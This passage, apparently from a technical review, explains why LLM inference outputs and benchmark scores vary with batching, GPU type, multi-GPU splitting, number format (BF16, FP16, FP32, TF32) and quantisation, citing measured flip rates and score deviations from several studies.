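| Reuse of a cached prefix | 3 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

In most columns, prefix reuse and the switch between prefill and decode changed the logits more often than batching did, although there were only 14 prefix tests. Most of these mismatches would not change the chosen token, but they show that holding the batch size constant is not enough to keep the arithmetic the same.

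Some models also depend on the batch in a way unrelated to rounding. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Some systems limit how many tokens an expert may accept from one batch. If the companions' tokens fill an expert, the system may drop the target's token from that expert or send it elsewhere, so that different weights process it. This effect depends on the companions' content as well as their number, and a more precise number format would not prevent it. Qi and colleagues leave this problem for future work, since they tested only models without experts.

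The problem arises only where such a limit exists. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, and its 1,000 replies became identical once Thinking Machines replaced the kernels. Dropped tokens are therefore an unlikely cause of the variation in that experiment.

### Shapes at which batching changes nothing

Batch invariance can also occur by accident. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty repeated their comparison of single and batched sequences at five sequence lengths, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in BF16 on an NVIDIA L4. They recorded how often batching changed the gap between the top two logits by any amount.

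| Batch size | 256 tokens | 288 tokens | 320 tokens | 384 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53.8% | 56.2% | 54.1% | 53.5% | none |
| 16 | 54.8% | 55.9% | 54.3% | 54.3% | none |
| 32 | 54.8% | 55.2% | none | none | none |

Someone who tested this model only at a length of 512 would conclude that batching has no effect, but at 384 they would find changes at more than half of the steps for two of the three batch sizes. The difference probably arises because at some shapes the kernels happen to use the same reduction order for a single sequence as for a batch.

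The paper presents this as a warning about measurement and advises against relying on it, because the safe shapes are specific to one kernel library, one GPU and one model. A published flip rate means little without the sequence length and batch size. A "no difference" result also needs checking at other shapes, particularly since real benchmark questions vary in length.

The paper found no batch effect when the same operation ran through Metal, Apple's GPU software, at three matrix sizes in both 16-bit formats. Batching can change results because of floating-point rounding, but whether it does depends on how programmers wrote the kernels.

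### Whether smaller batches vary more

Yuan and colleagues concluded that smaller batches make outputs less stable. At each batch size, they ran the same questions on two GPU types and two numbers of GPUs, and measured how much the probability of the top token varied across the four setups. In BF16, it varied less at a batch size of 32 than at 8 in 18 of 20 model-benchmark combinations, but only by about 8% on average. They suggest that small batches need more sequential steps, in which rounding errors build up, but did not test this explanation.

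Their accuracy figures don't show the same trend. For the reasoning model on the 30-problem contest, the standard deviation of accuracy in BF16 rose from 7.2 points at a batch size of 8 to 8.6 at 16 and 12.6 at 32. In FP16 it fell from 7.9 to 5.0 to 4.2 over the same batch sizes. Each figure comes from only four runs, so neither trend is strong evidence.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty later found that batch size hardly matters. They compared sequences run alone with the same sequences in batches of 2 to 64, and the typical change in the gap between the top two logits varied by only 3% across those batch sizes. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics, which suggests that the kernels used the same reduction order for all three.

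The two findings are compatible because Yuan and colleagues measured how much the hardware matters at a given batch size, while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how much a result changes when a sequence is run in a batch instead of alone. The second finding is better evidence of the effect of batch size itself, although it comes from a very small model. Neither finding is a good reason to expect more stable scores from larger batches.

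Whether two runs use the same reduction order matters more, and that order doesn't change steadily with batch size. When Verma ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B, the reply in a batch of 8 differed from the reply it gave alone, starting at token 58. The reply didn't change in a batch of 32 or in either of two batches of 128. Yuan and colleagues' contest scores also vary irregularly with batch size. At batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32, the reasoning model solved 14, 14 and 11 problems on two A100 GPUs, and 13, 16 and 14 on four.

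Larger batches can be less repeatable when the companions change. When Qi and colleagues split Gemma 3 4B over two GPUs and shuffled the companions, the target's text matched in 100% of pairs at a batch size of 1, 72.4% at 2, 43.6% at 4 and 21.8% at 8. Padding probably explains much of this. The longest question in a batch sets the padded length. In a batch of two that is often the target, but in a batch of eight it is usually a companion, so the padded length changes with every draw.

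## GPU model and number of GPUs

Moving a model to a different type of GPU can change its results even if the batch shapes stay the same. The new GPU may run a different kernel, which adds the same numbers in a different order, and its circuits may round differently within a single instruction. Splitting the model over several GPUs also regroups some of the sums.

### Kernel choice

NVIDIA's cuBLAS library contains many matrix-multiplication kernels and picks one based on the GPU's architecture and the shape of the matrices. One GPU normally repeats its own results, but Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that two architectures need not use the same kernel.

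GPUs have different numbers of cores, which is one reason software chooses different kernels for them. The three NVIDIA models in the study have 108 cores (A100), 114 (H100) and 142 (L40S). A split-K kernel may split each sum into a different number of parts depending on the GPU. For one matrix multiplication, a common rule for setting this number gave 2 parts on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100. These settings would split a sum of 4,096 terms into parts of 2,048, 512 and 256 terms respectively.

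Cooper and colleagues tested how often kernel choice changes the result. They ran seven shapes of matrix multiplication in FP32 with cuBLAS, using identical inputs on an A100, an H100 and an L40S. The A100 and L40S outputs differed bitwise for all seven shapes, the H100 and L40S outputs for five, and the A100 and H100 outputs for four. Where two GPUs' outputs differed, 88% to 99% of the output numbers were different, though by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale.

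These differences came from the order of addition. The circuits that did the FP32 arithmetic follow the IEEE standard, and the researchers' own kernels, which fix the order, gave identical bits on all three GPUs for every shape. When two GPUs agreed under cuBLAS, they had happened to use the same kernel.

Some software chooses kernels by *autotuning*, which means timing several versions on the local GPU and keeping the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on three GPUs for nine shapes, with 18 tile layouts and four ways of splitting the sums. The search selected the same version on all three GPUs for only three of the nine shapes. Repeating it on the A100 changed the selected version for one shape, because two versions were almost equally fast. An engine that autotunes at start-up could therefore change its arithmetic after a restart on the same GPU.

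Choosing a different kernel configuration does not always change the bits of the result. The autotuned kernels gave identical results on all three GPUs for seven of the nine shapes. Unlike the number of splits, a tile's height and width don't affect how the terms of a sum are grouped.

### Arithmetic inside tensor cores

Most 16-bit matrix multiplication runs on tensor cores (AMD calls them matrix cores), which don't follow the IEEE floating-point standard. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) explains that rounding after every multiplication and addition would need relatively expensive circuitry. Instead, a typical tensor core lines up several products with the largest one, cuts off every bit beyond a fixed position, adds them all at once, and converts the total to FP32.

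Manufacturers rarely document these details, so researchers work them out by feeding in carefully chosen numbers. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, compared several generations from both companies. These are their findings for BF16 inputs:

| GPU | Products added at once | Fraction bits kept | Final rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 8 | 24 | toward zero |
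| NVIDIA H100 and B200 | 16 | 25 | toward zero |
| AMD MI100 | 2 | all | to nearest |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | 24 | to nearest |

One extra bit can change the result of a sum. Suppose a tensor core adds five products, one equal to 1 and four equal to 2⁻²⁵. The exact total is 1 + 2⁻²³, which is the next FP32 number above 1. An H100 keeps the 25th fraction bit of each small product, so it returns this total. An A100 drops that bit, so all four small products become 0 and it returns 1. The two results differ whatever the order of the five products.

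*Hawkeye* (2026) also reconstructed NVIDIA's arithmetic from tests and likewise found that the A100's generation adds 16 products in two stages with 24 bits, while the H100's adds them in one stage with 25 bits.

Two GPUs can handle one number format the same way and another differently. The H100 and B200 handle BF16 alike, but for 8-bit floating-point inputs the H100 keeps 13 fraction bits and the B200 keeps 25. GPUs of the same generation can also differ. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) found that different versions of the A100 agreed bit for bit, while an RTX A6000, from the same NVIDIA generation, used a different reduction order.

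Khattak and colleagues conclude that software cannot make the matrix units of different devices produce the same results. A program can only avoid using those units, as Cooper and colleagues' fixed-order kernels do.

### TF32 in place of FP32

Tensor cores can also reduce the precision of calculations that a user believes are in FP32. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, software may send FP32 matrix multiplications to tensor cores, which first round the inputs to TF32. This format has the same exponent range as FP32 but only 10 stored fraction bits, as many as FP16. The output is still in FP32, so the user can't tell from its format that precision was lost.

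PyTorch's setting for turning off TF32 doesn't affect kernels written in Triton, a language for programming GPUs. Cooper and colleagues turned TF32 off in PyTorch on every machine, but their Triton kernels still used it unless standard FP32 was requested separately for each operation. The largest error, measured against a 64-bit calculation, was about 160 times as large with TF32 as with standard FP32.

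In the typical decode case, TF32 took 42% as long as true FP32, and an autotuner allowed to use TF32 selected it in 26 of 27 cases. A run labelled "FP32" may therefore have used TF32 for some operations.

With TF32, the A100 and L40S produced matching results on all nine test shapes, and both differed from the H100 on all nine. The A100 and L40S use the same TF32 instruction, while the H100 uses a different one. In the cuBLAS test, however, the A100 and L40S results differed on every shape. Matching results from two GPUs in one test are therefore poor evidence that their results will match with another kernel or number format.

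### Effects on text and scores

Cooper and colleagues measured how often such differences change the text by running three language models on four benchmarks with greedy decoding in BF16. Each run used one GPU, the same software versions and a batch size of 32. The table gives the percentage of problems on which at least two of the three GPU models produced different tokens. The number in brackets is the average position of the first differing token in the outputs that diverged.

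| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.6% (65) | 79.6% (106) | 86.7% (153) | 30.8% (114) |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8% (99) | 83.6% (204) | 100% (204) | 99.5% (131) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 88.9% (104) | 93.0% (189) | 100% (208) | 100% (145) |

Some of this divergence probably comes from batching. When the researchers kept the GPU fixed and changed only the random seed, which greedy decoding doesn't use, up to 25.4% of output pairs still differed because the batches had changed. That figure isn't directly comparable with the table, which counts a problem as divergent if any pair of GPUs disagreed under any of three seeds, giving each problem several chances to be counted.

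The divergence is about as common as expected from the margins between the top two logits. Between two GPUs, this margin typically shifted by 0.063 in BF16. About 1% of steps had a margin below 0.1, and the chance of a smaller margin was roughly proportional to its size, so a shift of 0.063 would exceed the margin at about 0.6% of steps. About half of those shifts would go in the direction that causes a flip, giving a flip rate of about 0.3% per token, at the lower end of the range that Chu and colleagues measured for batching. The same pipeline in FP32 gave much smaller shifts, and at most 0.51% of problems diverged on any benchmark.

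None of these results show that one GPU scores better than another. Cooper and colleagues compared the accuracy of two methods of computing in FP32, not of the three GPUs.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, did measure scores on two GPU types. They ran two conventional 7-billion-parameter models on four H100s and on four A100s. Their published standard deviations correspond to these gaps between the two, in percentage points:

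| Benchmark | Type | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | multiple choice | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| WinoGrande | multiple choice | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | multiple choice | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HumanEval | code | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| MBPP | code | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The multiple-choice scores hardly changed, like the MMLU scores described earlier. For HumanEval, the study replaced Llama 2 with a version trained on code. Each model's HumanEval score differed by 3.7 points between the two GPU types, which is six of the 164 problems. One model solved 76 problems on one GPU type and 82 on the other, and the second model solved 6 and 12.

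These HumanEval results are the clearest sign of a score difference between two NVIDIA GPUs, but they don't show that the GPU caused it. The study repeated runs with fixed settings only for a *diffusion* language model, which fills in many masked tokens at once instead of writing one at a time. It is therefore unclear how much the two conventional models' scores would have varied on the same GPU. The result files also don't record the software versions for every run.

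Fang and colleagues compared the diffusion models' results on individual questions as well as their averages. One model had exactly the same accuracy on WinoGrande with both GPU types, although 0.63% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Equal numbers must have switched in each direction. On HumanEval, a second diffusion model produced different code for 54.9% of problems and a different pass-or-fail result for 9.8%.

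### Splitting a model over several GPUs

A large model may not fit in one GPU's memory. *Tensor parallelism* splits each layer over several GPUs. In a matrix multiplication, each GPU can either compute whole dot products for some of the outputs, or compute some of the terms of every dot product, in which case the GPUs must then add their partial sums together. With the second method, the number of GPUs determines where each sum is split.

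Suppose the four quarters of a dot product sum to 1, 0.003, 0.003 and 0.003 respectively, and the GPUs exchange partial sums in BF16, rounding after each addition. As in the earlier BF16 example, totals between 1 and about 1.0039 round down to 1.

- *Four GPUs*: each holds one quarter. 1 + 0.003 rounds to 1, and adding the other two quarters one at a time leaves the total at 1.
- *Two GPUs*: each holds two quarters. The first GPU's total, 1.003, rounds to 1, and the second GPU's total is about 0.006. Adding them gives 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078125.

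The exact sum is 1.009, so the two-GPU result is closer. Four GPUs would get the same result as two if they added the three small quarters first. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that communication libraries choose the order of addition based on the message size, the number of GPUs and how they are connected.

Rhyner and colleagues tested the effect on generated text using AMD MI350X GPUs. With PyTorch's deterministic mode on, Qwen3-8B answered 32 general-knowledge questions in BF16, writing 64 tokens for each with greedy decoding. The reference run handled one question at a time on one GPU, and repeating it gave identical results. In batches of four, 29 of the 32 replies matched the reference on one GPU, and 25 matched on four GPUs. Deterministic mode made the reference run repeatable, but the replies still changed with batch size and GPU count.

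The drop from 29 to 25 is weak evidence that splitting the model adds to the effect of batching, because the sample is small. The setup was also unusual, since it recomputed the whole text at every step instead of using a KV cache. Nobody scored the replies, so the test did not measure accuracy. The split had a far larger effect on a version of the model that computed in a 4-bit format. With batching, 31 of that version's replies matched on one GPU and none matched on four.

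In a separate training experiment, Rhyner and colleagues used four GPUs without splitting any sums between them, and the ordinary training software gave the same losses as on one GPU. Using more GPUs need not change the arithmetic if each dot product stays on one GPU and the kernels keep the same reduction order. Running a complete copy of the model on each GPU also avoids splitting sums, though it changes which questions share a batch.

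Evidence about scores is thin here too. In Yuan and colleagues' contest scores, given earlier, neither two nor four A100s were consistently ahead.

### GPUs from different manufacturers

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) contains the largest comparison of scores between manufacturers. Roig ran models on NVIDIA's H200, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi3, using the vLLM engine on all three. Each model read a long set of documents and answered questions about them. Seven models ran on both the H200 and the MI300X at temperature zero with about 32,000 tokens of text. Each model's overall accuracy differed between the two GPUs by 0.24 to 0.94 percentage points, averaging 0.58. Five models scored higher on the MI300X and two on the H200.

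The study also measured how often models invented answers to questions about things that weren't in the documents. The largest gap between the two manufacturers' GPUs was 2.58 points, for Qwen3-235B. But two servers with the same type of NVIDIA GPU differed by 2.38 points on that model, so most of the gap may have a cause other than the manufacturer.

Roig concludes that hardware does not meaningfully affect evaluation results, partly because changing the temperature changed the scores more. That is a lenient standard, since changing the temperature deliberately alters how the model picks its tokens. Average scores on this task usually stay within a point across hardware, which is reassuring for choosing a server but not for ranking two models half a point apart. The data don't show how many individual answers changed. Another model, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 2 to 3 points higher on the H200,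 which Roig suspects was due to different versions of vLLM.

The published Gaudi3 comparison used a temperature of 1, so random sampling contributed to the differences. The largest gaps between platforms ranged from 0.20 to 1.45 points for the seven models listed.

Larger differences have appeared in training. Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in a 4-bit format on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, using each company's own matrix libraries. Both runs started from the same weights and used the same data, but their losses differed from the first step. Over 200 steps, the median difference was 0.75% on educational web text, with a peak of 13%, and 1.19% on source code, with a peak of 20%. These are differences in training loss in a very coarse format and cannot be converted into a change in benchmark accuracy.

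There is even less evidence for other chips. Fu and colleagues measured token probabilities on a Huawei processor, and the Apple test described earlier compared batch sizes on Apple's own software, but neither compared benchmark scores with those from an NVIDIA GPU. None of these studies compares scores on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips with scores on a GPU, so the size of any difference remains unknown.

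## 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic

Changing the GPU, the number of GPUs or the batch size alters the order of addition, and the number format determines how large the resulting rounding differences are. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues measured how much the format affects benchmark scores.

### Twelve configurations in three formats

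They ran four models in vLLM with greedy decoding: two reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) and two conventional ones (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). The five benchmarks were AIME'24 (the 30-problem mathematics contest mentioned earlier), MATH500 (500 math problems), and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

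The 12 configurations combined two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The researchers ran each configuration in BF16, FP16 and FP32. Each cell below gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, for BF16 / FP16 / FP32.

| Benchmark | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
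|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 |
| MATH500 | 1.04 / 1.12 / 0.12 | 1.59 / 0.73 / 0.23 | 0.83 / 0.36 / 0 | 0.94 / 0.34 / 0.13 |
| LiveCodeBench easy | 1.67 / 1.28 / 0.37 | 2.31 / 1.92 / 0.29 | 0.79 / 0.48 / 0 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.25 |
| LiveCodeBench medium | 2.28 / 2.21 / 0.44 | 2.08 / 1.84 / 0.78 | 1.44 / 0.24 / 0 | 0.70 / 0.48 / 0.44 |
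| LiveCodeBench hard | 1.19 / 1.98 / 0.42 | 2.15 / 1.90 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0 / 0 | 0.65 / 0 / 0 |

The paper's abstract describes the 9.15 as "up to 9% variation in accuracy". It is a standard deviation in percentage points, so individual runs can differ by more. Each of the 30 AIME problems is worth 3.3 points, which makes the standard deviation slightly less than three problems. On the A100s alone, the BF16 results given earlier ranged from 11 problems solved (36.7%) to 16 (53.3%). In FP32, the model solved 13 problems in every configuration.

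The standard deviation of 9.15 points may be high by chance. If all 30 results were independent coin tosses, the standard deviation would be √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and the model presumably solves some problems reliably, so its standard deviation should be lower. It was 5.4 points on the A100s and 11.8 on the L40S GPUs. A standard deviation estimated from 12 runs is uncertain by about a fifth, so the table is weak evidence for any single comparison between BF16 and FP16. FP16 varied more than BF16 in 3 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, all with reasoning models.

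The evidence for FP32 is much stronger. Its standard deviation was never larger than that of either 16-bit format and never exceeded 0.78 points. This makes an FP32 score more repeatable but not necessarily higher. Across the six A100 configurations, the same reasoning model averaged 45.6% on AIME in BF16 and scored 43.3% every time in FP32.

On MATH500, that model's standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point, or five problems. The benchmark's larger size reduces the variation, as does the model's accuracy of about 87%, which leaves fewer problems that it solves in some runs but not others. The conventional models varied almost as much on this benchmark, at 0.83 and 0.94 points. So their small variation on AIME is due both to their shorter answers and to how few AIME problems they solve, which limits how much their scores can change.

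### How often the text changed

The text changed far more often than the scores. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, at least two of the 12 outputs differed on 99.6% of problems in BF16 and 86.0% in FP16. For FP32, the paper gives 2.2% in its main text and 5.8% in an appendix table. The outputs first differed, on average, at token 65 in BF16, token 395 in FP16 and token 1,826 in FP32.

FP32 makes flips rare but does not eliminate them. On the hard LiveCodeBench problems, 24% of one reasoning model's outputs and 30% of the other's still diverged, typically after thousands of tokens. Accuracy varied little, with standard deviations of less than one problem.

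### Random sampling

Many researchers avoid greedy decoding and instead sample several answers to each question, then report the average accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tested whether this removes the problem, using a temperature of 0.7 and the six A100 configurations. These are the standard deviations for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, in percentage points, with the greedy results from the same six configurations for comparison:

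| Method | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one answer per problem | 5.44 | 3.50 | 0 |
| Average of 16 sampled answers | 1.72 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| Average of 64 sampled answers | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Averaging removed most of the BF16 variation, but with 64 samples the order of the formats reversed and FP32 varied most. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small benchmark and the randomness of sampling. A rough calculation supports their explanation. If the model had a 50% chance of solving each problem, sampling alone would give a standard deviation of √(0.25/(30 × 64)), or 1.1 points, so all three figures in the last row are within ordinary sampling noise.

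Across all four models, FP32 varied less than BF16 in 10 of 12 comparisons. The other exception was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AIME with 16 samples. On MATH500, with four samples per problem, the reasoning model's standard deviations were 0.32, 0.15 and 0.10 points, which is the expected order.

The number format can matter even when the random draws are the same. Rounding can move the boundary between two tokens' probability ranges past a draw, so that the draw selects a different token. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 11.46% on AIME in all six FP32 configurations with 16 samples, while its BF16 average ranged from 9.4% to 11.3%.

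### BF16 against FP16 on one machine

Yuan and colleagues compared configurations that used the same number format, while Du and colleagues changed only the format. They ran the same models in BF16 and FP16 on one NVIDIA A10G, one prompt at a time, usually with 100 prompts and up to 256 tokens per answer. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical results.

Switching formats can change the rounding of the weights as well as the intermediate results, so the two runs may use very slightly different models. Any difference in their scores may then come from the weights, the arithmetic or both.

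Between 49% and 100% of outputs differed, depending on the model and benchmark. For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59% differed on GSM8K, 64% on HumanEval and 70% on MBPP, another set of programming problems. On 50 problems from MATH500, only 56% differed, even though its answers there were longer, averaging about 600 tokens. The tasks were different, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length, but it shows that length alone is a poor predictor of how many outputs will differ.

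The 100% figure includes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose outputs typically diverged by the seventh token. Some Qwen-based models produced invalid values internally in FP16, which often happens when a number exceeds the format's range. But the same DeepSeek model scored 90% to 91% on MATH500 in both 16-bit formats in Yuan and colleagues' sampling test, so the failure probably depends on the software and kernels as well as the model.

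Average accuracy can hide these differences. Qwen2.5-3B scored 27% on GSM8K in BF16 and 28% in FP16, even though 19% of its answers changed between right and wrong. The changes nearly cancelled out, since 9 answers were right only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. For Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 66% with the chat format it was trained on, only 2% of answers changed between right and wrong. Qwen2.5-3B had received a bare prompt, so the prompt, the model or both could explain why more of its answers changed.

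FP16 results were much closer than BF16 results to those from FP32. TinyLlama's FP16 output matched its FP32 output on 90% of prompts, compared with 42% for BF16. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 82% and 23%. FP16 is therefore the better 16-bit substitute for FP32 when a model's values fit within FP16's range.

Differences can be larger on unusual inputs. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PrecisionDiff, a tool that searches for inputs on which the same model behaves differently in two formats. Because the tool looks for these inputs deliberately, its high success rates do not apply to ordinary benchmark questions.

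### How much the final projection matters

In the last step before choosing a token, the *final projection*, the model multiplies its hidden state by a large matrix to produce one logit per vocabulary token. Du and colleagues argue that this step matters most for differences between BF16 and FP16.

Applying the output projection to the hidden state after each of TinyLlama's layers shows which token was leading at that point. On prompts whose outputs later diverged, the leading token was the same in BF16 and FP16 at least 93% of the time at every layer before the last. After the last layer, this fell to 76%, although the top two candidates were almost always the same pair in both formats.

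Du and colleagues found further evidence with a repair that takes little compute. When the margin was below 0.001, they recalculated only the final projection in FP32. For logits between 8 and 16, neighbouring numbers are 0.0625 apart in BF16 and 0.0078 apart in FP16, so a margin that small is in effect an exact tie. The repair affected about 1% of steps and raised the share of identical GSM8K outputs from 41% to 63% for TinyLlama and from 31% to 67% for Llama 3.2 3B. Recalculating just the top two logits worked about as well. The gain was only 8 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 3 for Qwen2.5-3B and zero for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

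Another of their experiments suggests that much of the error comes from layers before the final projection. For 34 flips, they replaced the BF16 run's hidden state at one point with the FP16 run's and left the remaining steps in BF16. When they replaced it just before the final projection, the model produced FP16's token in 71% of cases and BF16's original token in 21%. Most of these flips therefore depended on differences already present in the hidden state, and the projection's own arithmetic accounted for perhaps a fifth. The projection is still a convenient place for a repair because near-ties are resolved there.

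The repair also has clear limits:

- *Batch size*: in a separate test on TinyLlama, the gain was 17 points at a batch size of 1, about 7 at 2 and 4, and zero at 8. Batching changes the reduction order throughout the model, which a repair at the end cannot undo.
- *8-bit arithmetic*: when only the final projection used an 8-bit format (FP8), a repair with a wider threshold made all of TinyLlama's outputs match. When every matrix multiplication in the layers used FP8 too, only 10% of outputs matched to begin with, and the repair added 1 point.
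- *GPU type*: for Qwen2.5-3B, the gain was 3 points on the A10G, 14 on an A100 and 20 on an L4.

Using FP32 for the final projection also did not help when both runs used BF16. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) compared the Jais model on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and found that the projection's own arithmetic added nothing to the mismatch. The projection may matter more in Du and colleagues' comparison because BF16 and FP16 round logits to different sets of numbers, whereas two runs in the same format round them to the same set.

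A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, where one program generates a model's answers and another uses them to train it. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) cites earlier findings that computing the final projection in FP32 did not stop training from collapsing, and proposes using FP16 instead of BF16.

### Why more FP32 can help or hurt

Yuan and colleagues found that FP32 makes results agree, while Du and colleagues report that extending FP32 beyond the final projection makes agreement worse. The two findings are compatible, because Du and colleagues were extending it through only part of the model. These are their results for TinyLlama on 100 GSM8K questions:

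| What both runs computed in FP32 | Identical outputs |
|---|---|
| Nothing (BF16 against FP16) | 41% |
| Final projection, only at near-ties | 63% |
| Final projection, at every step | 60% |
| Final projection and some of the preceding steps | 44–52% |
| Everything, with weights stored in BF16 and FP16 | 88% |
| Everything, from the same FP32 weights | 100% |

Partial FP32 was worse than repairing only the near-ties, but no worse than leaving the runs unchanged. Each percentage is uncertain by about 10 points, so 44% is not clearly different from 41%, or 60% from 63%.

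FP32 cannot restore information that an earlier step has rounded away. Suppose a hidden value should be 1.004 and the next step multiplies it by 16.

- *FP32 only for the multiplication*: BF16 has already stored the value as 1.0078125, and FP16 as 1.00390625. Exact multiplication gives 16.125 in one run and 16.0625 in the other, a difference of 0.0625.
- *FP32 throughout*: both runs keep the value at about 1.004 and get about 16.064.

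Partial FP32 can also introduce new differences. It changes the logits at steps where the two runs already agreed, and Du and colleagues suggest that this leads the runs to generate different token sequences, with new flips. That would explain why recalculating more than the near-ties did not help, although they did not trace the new flips individually.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, every FP32 run started from the same weights and used FP32 throughout. Only the order of addition differed, so the errors started small and usually stayed small. Their LayerCast method, which stores weights in BF16 but calculates everything in FP32, was about as stable. Storing weights in 16 bits is therefore not a problem as long as every run stores the same values. The 88% in the table is below 100% because the two runs' stored weights differed.

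The precision of the values passed between steps matters too. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* explains that using FP32 for all kernels and intermediate results would eliminate the rounding between kernels. In the NVIDIA–AMD comparison, using FP32 in more parts of the model had little extra benefit while the values passed between those parts were still in BF16.

### Agreement on tasks a model cannot solve

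On HumanEval, TinyLlama's BF16 and FP16 runs had the same pass-or-fail result on all 164 problems, even though 68% of the programs differed. We can learn almost nothing from this about the effect of the number format, because the model solved only 0.6% of the problems, and two different wrong programs count as agreement.

If two runs solve shares *p* and *q* of the problems independently of each other, they can be expected to agree on a share *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) by chance, a useful comparison for their actual agreement.

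| Model and test | Accuracy, BF16 and FP16 | Agreement expected by chance | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, HumanEval | 0.6% and 0.6% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HumanEval | 50.0% and 52.4% | 50.0% | 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 27% and 28% | 60.1% | 81% |

Qwen2.5-3B's agreement on code is far above chance, but its 81% agreement on math is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. All four code problems whose result changed were solved in FP16 and not in BF16. Four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight, so they don't show that FP16 is better at code.

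Low accuracy can make a score look stable in the same way. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's BF16 scores on the hard LiveCodeBench problems had a standard deviation of only 1.19 points, but the model solved 6% to 7% of those problems on the A100s.

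## 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation

Quantising a model to 8 or 4 bits replaces its weights with nearby values, so the model computes a slightly different function and its logits would differ even with exact arithmetic. Changing the GPU or batch size does not change the weights, so it can affect the logits only because the arithmetic is inexact.

A quantised model can score differently from the original because it has become worse at the task. Token flips may also have changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, as happens when only the rounding order changes. Averaging runs on different GPUs reduces the second effect but not the first, because the stored weights contain the same errors in every run.

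### One group of weights at 8 and 4 bits

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides the weights into groups and spreads the available codes evenly between each group's smallest and largest weight. In the version that Kurtić, Marques and colleagues give in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024), a group with *b* bits per weight has the step size, or *scale*,

*s* = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

Each weight *x* is stored as the whole number *q* nearest to (*x* − min)/*s*, where min is the smallest weight in the group and *s* is the step size. The engine restores the weight as min + *s* × *q*. If a group of five weights runs from −0.30 to 0.45, its range is 0.75, so the step is 0.75/255 = 0.00294 at 8 bits and 0.75/15 = 0.05 at 4 bits.

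| Original weight | 8-bit code | Restored from 8 bits | 4-bit code | Restored from 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.3000 | 0 | −0.30 |
| −0.12 | 61 | −0.1206 | 4 | −0.10 |
| 0.03 | 112 | 0.0294 | 7 | 0.05 |
| 0.07 | 126 | 0.0706 | 7 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 | 255 | 0.4500 | 15 | 0.45 |

At 4 bits, 0.03 and 0.07 become the same number. If all five inputs are 1, the original weights give a dot product of 0.13, the 8-bit weights 0.1294 and the 4-bit weights 0.15.

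One unusually large weight makes the whole group less accurate. If the last weight were 4.5 instead of 0.45, the 4-bit step would be 0.32 and the three middle weights would all become 0.02. Smaller groups confine this loss of accuracy to fewer weights, but they take up more memory because each group needs its own scale.

### What the labels mean

An engine can quantise weights, activations (the intermediate values that the model computes for each token) and the KV cache separately. A label such as W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. These labels don't cover the KV cache, which has its own setting.

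| Format | Each stored value | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| INT8, INT4 | whole number | one per group, row or token |
| FP8 (E4M3) | floating point with 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits | often one per tensor, row or token |
| MXFP4 | floating point with 2 exponent bits and 1 fraction bit | a power of two, shared by 32 values |
| NVFP4 | same as MXFP4 | an FP8 number shared by 16 values, plus one scale for the whole tensor |

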